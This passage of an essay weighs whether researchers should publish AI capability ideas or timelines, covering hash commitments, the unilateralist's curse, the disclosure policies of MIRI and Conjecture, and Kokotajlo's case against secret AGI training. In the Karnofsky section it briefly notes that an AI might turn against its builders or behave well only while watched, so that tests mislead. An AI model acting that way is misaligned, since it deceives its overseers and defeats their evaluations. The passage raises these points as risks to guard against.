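The case for delay is that the researcher may later understand better where her idea leads. MIRI made this argument for its own research in its 2018 announcement, and accepted that some delays could be very long. But Nate Soares also wrote that waiting gives other people less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort discovering it independently. Conjecture adds that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

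A delay therefore works best with a date and a condition. The researcher might decide to publish in a year unless an experiment suggests that X is stronger than she thought. If she sets neither, she can easily end up never publishing, even though she never decided not to.

A *cryptographic hash* would let her prove later what she had written. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the text changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find another text that gives the same string. She would post the string today, and when she released the draft years later, anyone could run it through the function and check that the result matched the posted string.

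She should add a long random string to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, if the text is short and predictable, such as "AGI by 2035 through X", a computer can try every combination of 1,000 approaches and 50 dates in well under a second and see which one matches. She should also publish only one hash, or say in advance how many there will be, because a forecaster who posted hashes of 50 different predictions could later reveal only the successful one.

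A forecaster who publishes a hash of a secret reason would be unable to change that reason unnoticed after a missed date. An organisation that says its reasons for short timelines are too dangerous to share could publish a hash of them now and the reasons later, so that outsiders could eventually judge them. The hash would not help anybody decide today whether to believe the organisation.

### Pairing the date with the danger

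In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote about the danger of half-understood warnings in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagines someone who wants to convince a friend that AI could be enormously powerful within our lifetimes and that building it too fast could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing AI could be that powerful, so the person starts with that claim. But it is also the easier claim to understand, and the friend accepts only that one and sets out to make sure the right country builds powerful AI first.

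Karnofsky thinks this is especially likely among national security officials, who are more used to asking whether their country is ahead than to considering dangers that threaten every country. He writes that he has seen it happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples. Like Taylor's outsider, his readers therefore have a plausible claim that they can't check.

He has mixed feelings about spreading only the message that powerful AI may be near. He feels the same about calling AI dangerous without explaining how, partly because "dangerous" suggests "powerful". People who don't understand the danger may also relax too soon when the faults they have heard about become rarer.

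He would add some less intuitive points. AI could turn against the people who build it, so finishing first would not protect them. A system might behave well only while people are watching, so reassuring tests can mislead. And developers should have to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. His standard is demanding because he wants listeners to understand enough to hold their own in a detailed argument.

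The researcher could find out whether her post meets this standard by asking a few readers what they would now advise a minister to do. If they answer "build it before China does", she should rewrite it. The warnings would not protect X, however, because an engineer can copy the architecture and skip the paragraphs about risk.

### When ten people can each publish

Now suppose that ten researchers, rather than one, have each thought of X, all of them want what is best for the world, and any of them could publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that if each member of such a group follows their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should. They called this the *unilateralist's curse*.

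The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the *winner's curse* in auctions, which *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins by describing. The highest bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who publishes is the one with the highest opinion of publishing, and that opinion is likely to be too high.

Suppose publishing X would do one unit of net harm. The ten researchers estimate its value independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If one researcher's decision is enough to publish X, the chance that it comes out is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

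The table compares this with other ways to decide. The last column is for a different disclosure that would do one unit of good.

| Rule for the ten | Harmful disclosure comes out | Useful disclosure comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Anyone can publish, but only if they estimate the benefit at more than 1.12 units | 16% | 99.8% |
| At least six must be in favour | 0.2% | 98.7% |
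| They publish if the average of their estimates is positive | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Anyone can block | Almost 0% | 18% |

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. They consider three ways to apply it. In one, group members could share their evidence and arguments before anyone acts, which at best would work like averaging their estimates.

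If the researchers can't talk to each other, each could allow for the curse on her own. She would reason that her decision matters only if the other nine have all decided against publishing, which is evidence that she is wrong. So she would publish only if the benefit looked large. In the example, raising the threshold for the apparent benefit from zero to 1.12 units reduces the risk to what it would be with one person.

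They could instead agree to defer to the group, for instance by accepting a vote or an institution's decision even when they think it is wrong.

All three are harder to use for an obscure architecture than they appear in the table. The researcher doesn't know how many others have thought of X. If she is the only one, there is no curse to correct, and with a bar of 1.12 she would suppress more than half of the disclosures that would do one unit of good. Others who have said nothing may have considered X and decided against publishing, or may never have thought of it. To find out, she would have to tell people about X, which is what she is trying to avoid.

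People's errors also aren't really independent. Ten researchers who read the same forum and trust the same few people will tend to be wrong together. This weakens the curse, but it also makes averaging their opinions less effective at correcting a mistake.

The last row of the table shows the same problem in reverse. If any of the ten can block publication, the most pessimistic person decides, and a useful disclosure is blocked 82% of the time. A veto can also be informal. The people who discouraged Taylor from writing about timelines had no power to stop her, but she didn't write the post.

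A mistaken veto is easier to correct than a mistaken publication, because the group can still publish next year but can't make people forget what they have read. This is a reason to lean towards caution when publishing an architecture, but a much weaker one when publishing a date alone, which does little harm even if it is a mistake.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues the other side and cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues, who considered how the principle of conformity would have performed in the past and did not find clear support for it. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who acted against the opinion of their time. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule. It has less force for disclosures that could contribute to a catastrophe, because a society can learn from most failed reforms and inventions but might not survive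 a catastrophe to learn from it. It still counts against using the curse to discourage discussion of timelines in general.

### How MIRI changed direction

Under MIRI's 2018 policy, researchers would usually release a result only if they expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares argued that this would prevent leaks and also help people think. He and others at MIRI had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. Researchers reported thinking more freely when MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating process.

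He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support, and it would have to run a system for keeping secrets. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably.

In December 2020, he wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. We can't blame secrecy for this, because most ambitious research fails and nobody ran an open version for comparison. But the policy's known result is disappointing, and outsiders can't judge whether the unpublished work was dangerous enough to justify withholding it.

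In MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it wanted to explain its view of the situation to a broad audience.

Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and the public and officials had been more receptive than it expected. He had recently attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

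The update even included timelines. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers had estimated how far away AGI was. The median was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person saying 52. About seven years earlier, people at MIRI had discouraged Taylor from publishing her own estimate.

How much to disclose depends partly on what the speaker is trying to achieve, so MIRI's change of policy wasn't necessarily an admission that the old one had been wrong. In 2018 MIRI was trying to make discoveries and said it was deliberately leaving outreach to others. By 2024 it was trying to persuade governments to stop an industry, which is nearly impossible for an organisation that won't say when it expects the danger or why.

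### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture grew partly out of EleutherAI, an open online research group that had found dangerous information hard to handle in public. Conjecture's policy covered only information that could speed up AGI, not information that was merely embarrassing. Each project was secret, private or public. Named individuals could know about a secret project, and looser groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, could know about a private one.

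Besides code and new techniques, the list of presumed hazards included letting outsiders know that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published method for training networks faster. This is an attention hazard, and under such a rule the researcher couldn't cite the old paper behind X.

At Conjecture, any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities would normally start out secret. A private project could become public only if every member agreed, along with a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, as these outsiders. A coordinator, initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, knew every secret and had the final say on who else could learn one. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job.

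The outside reviewers are a sensible defence against the unilateralist's curse, because they stop one enthusiastic employee from deciding alone. But requiring every member to agree gives each of them a veto. If ten members judged as independently as in the example above, the rule would block most useful disclosures before the outsiders saw them. Conjecture accepted that its policy leaned towards caution, since it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

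Under one of its better rules, on honesty, staff were not supposed to volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but if someone asked directly, they should say that a policy prevented them from answering and explain why it existed. This keeps the secret without making the outsider guess whether there is one. The published document dates from the start of the policy, so it doesn't record how many leaks the rules prevented or how much useful work they held back.

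### What the large developers withhold

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. Both policies keep methods from rivals, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of either company's secrecy is due to safety and how much to business.

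Neither rule stops a company's leaders from talking about timelines, and Hassabis and Amodei often do. The companies have more or less settled on publishing forecasts and withholding methods, which is roughly what a cautious researcher might do too. But a six-month embargo only delays the spread of an idea, and competitors working on the same problem may find it before the embargo ends.

### Never publish, or decide each time

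In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, called on people to stop publishing ideas about AI. She argued that almost any insight helps people build superintelligence more than it helps them align it, because far more people, with far more resources, are trying to build it. She said alignment researchers should share ideas only in private with people they trust, and public forums should teach people to reason better, in the hope that some would then stop working on capabilities.

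She anticipated the usual excuses. An idea that is "already out there" can still get more attention, so she argued that nobody should spread it even slightly further. She didn't accept a small effect as an excuse if it was in the wrong direction. She also warned that calling an idea frightening tells people it is powerful. She admitted that there was no system for sharing research privately, and suggested that people without one keep their ideas to themselves.

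Several commenters doubted that stray ideas matter so much. One said it is hard to think of anything that helps capabilities a lot, and harder still to convince anyone of it without a strong reputation, because everybody is busy promoting their own approach. The valuable part is knowing which ideas work. Another added that most researchers outside the leading companies can't see where the frontier is, so they overestimate how new their insights are. The second commenter would still hesitate to publish a simple trick that had improved training in a real experiment.

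Others worried that if the rule made people afraid to say things, they might become afraid to think about them too. One commenter asked where the boundary lay, since research on music generation also brings money into AI, and in a sense Alan Turing's papers did too.

Leake is right that "someone has already said it" doesn't make repetition harmless. Americans used the patents more after a second publication, which supports her. But her rule depends only on the direction of an effect, and the size also matters when there is something to weigh against it. A post that brings AGI nine hours closer could still be worth publishing if it stops several research groups from spending a year on the wrong problem.

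Steven Byrnes prefers to decide case by case whether to publish his ideas about AI. Often he has an interesting idea and reasons that if it is true, people will have to discover it on the way to AGI anyway, so he doesn't publish it. He can keep thinking about the idea, and once somebody else has published it, he can freely discuss its implications for safety. He publishes other work when he thinks the benefits are larger. He finds these decisions stressful and never knows whether he got them right, but he considers deciding this way far better than following a blanket rule.

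Someone who disagreed with Byrnes thought people should stop worrying about timelines and ask how to reduce the risk from AI. This critic argued that fear makes an uncertain harm seem more likely than an equally uncertain benefit. Byrnes answered that timelines are part of the risk, and that some actions bring AGI much closer for almost no benefit. A person who has decided to ignore timelines will never notice those cases.

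His approach suits someone with good judgement and no deadline. But it gives little protection if many people have the idea, because the most optimistic of them decides when it becomes public. For the researcher, it would mean keeping X private while publishing any part of her reasoning about safety that doesn't depend on X.

A LessWrong moderator faced a later choice, about whether to promote something already public. In 2020 a post argued that AI might be in an overhang, because companies could afford to train models much larger than GPT-3. A reader asked the moderator why this wasn't an information hazard. The moderator gave several reasons:

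- Many people in machine learning already held the view, so changing a few more minds would make little difference, while a clear account of the arguments could help people coordinate.
- The post discussed safety more than whatever would otherwise take its place.
- Promotion would mainly bring it to readers who cared about safety, and it had already attracted a large audience elsewhere.

The point about readers is the strongest, because it compares what two audiences would do with the same text. The size of the existing audience is a good reason to promote the post but could not have justified writing it. Once somebody has made the first decision, each later one looks harmless, so the author bears more responsibility than the people who pass the post on.

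### The dispute over training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* forecaster, worries more that companies will say too little. He argued this in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he meant a system at least as good as the best human at every intellectual task, a higher bar than this discussion has mostly used.

He guessed that the public typically heard about a new leading capability three to nine months after it first existed inside a company. He expected the gap to grow because the leaders of an AGI project, fearing a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down, would keep the system secret while using it to automate their own research.

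A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI that these people wrongly believed to be aligned. If the AI happened to be aligned, they would hold more power than anyone in history.

He used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that the rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out through spying. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

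He did not want companies to release the models themselves. Instead he proposed that once a system passed certain benchmarks, its developer should:

- publish the scores of its best internal models;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally;
- publish its argument that the system is safe, and let employees criticise that argument in public without asking permission.

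He hoped this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for signs of misalignment. He admitted that it would also give some bad actors information sooner, but he thought that people often exaggerate this downside and that company leaders have a motive to do so.

A commenter under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought disclosure could greatly help a company's rivals. Chinese spies might learn everything anyway, but American companies probably don't spy on each other that well. Published scores and accounts of how a company uses its models could show rivals what to work on and help them raise very large investments. Rivals could also train their own models on the answers that outside researchers obtained, which is called *distillation*.

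Another participant replied that a company deciding for itself has good reasons to stay quiet, but that a rule for every company should be judged by whether the leader would use a longer head start to work on safety. If so, helping its rivals catch up does harm; otherwise, little is lost. This participant also suspected that people in the industry, and their investors, already know roughly what is happening. The public doesn't, and without a credible source it can dismiss the rumours as hype. The worried commenter was sympathetic to this, but still saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make companies spend less on safety.

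How much rivals would gain depends on what a company reveals. OpenAI revealed only scores and a general direction for o1, and DeepSeek, which already had a suitable algorithm, soon followed. A company that published only its scores would give away less, but rivals would still learn that the result was possible. Another commenter thought even secrecy would hide little, because everyone already knew what to work on next, such as longer tasks, better memory and fewer invented facts.

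Openness would not settle who controls the AI, either. One critic argued that the company's leaders or the president would still choose the system's goals, however many people were watching, because no existing procedure can fairly combine the wishes of all humanity. Part of Kokotajlo's reply is in the essay. The same few people would make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first and find it harder to take power by surprise.

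His argument is strongest for measurements and safety problems, which outsiders can study without knowing how to build the system. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would be a much smaller step. A few more people would see inside the companies, but the public would still depend on what those people could tell it. His proposal doesn't require companies to publish their training methods, so someone could accept all of it and still advise the researcher to keep X to herself.
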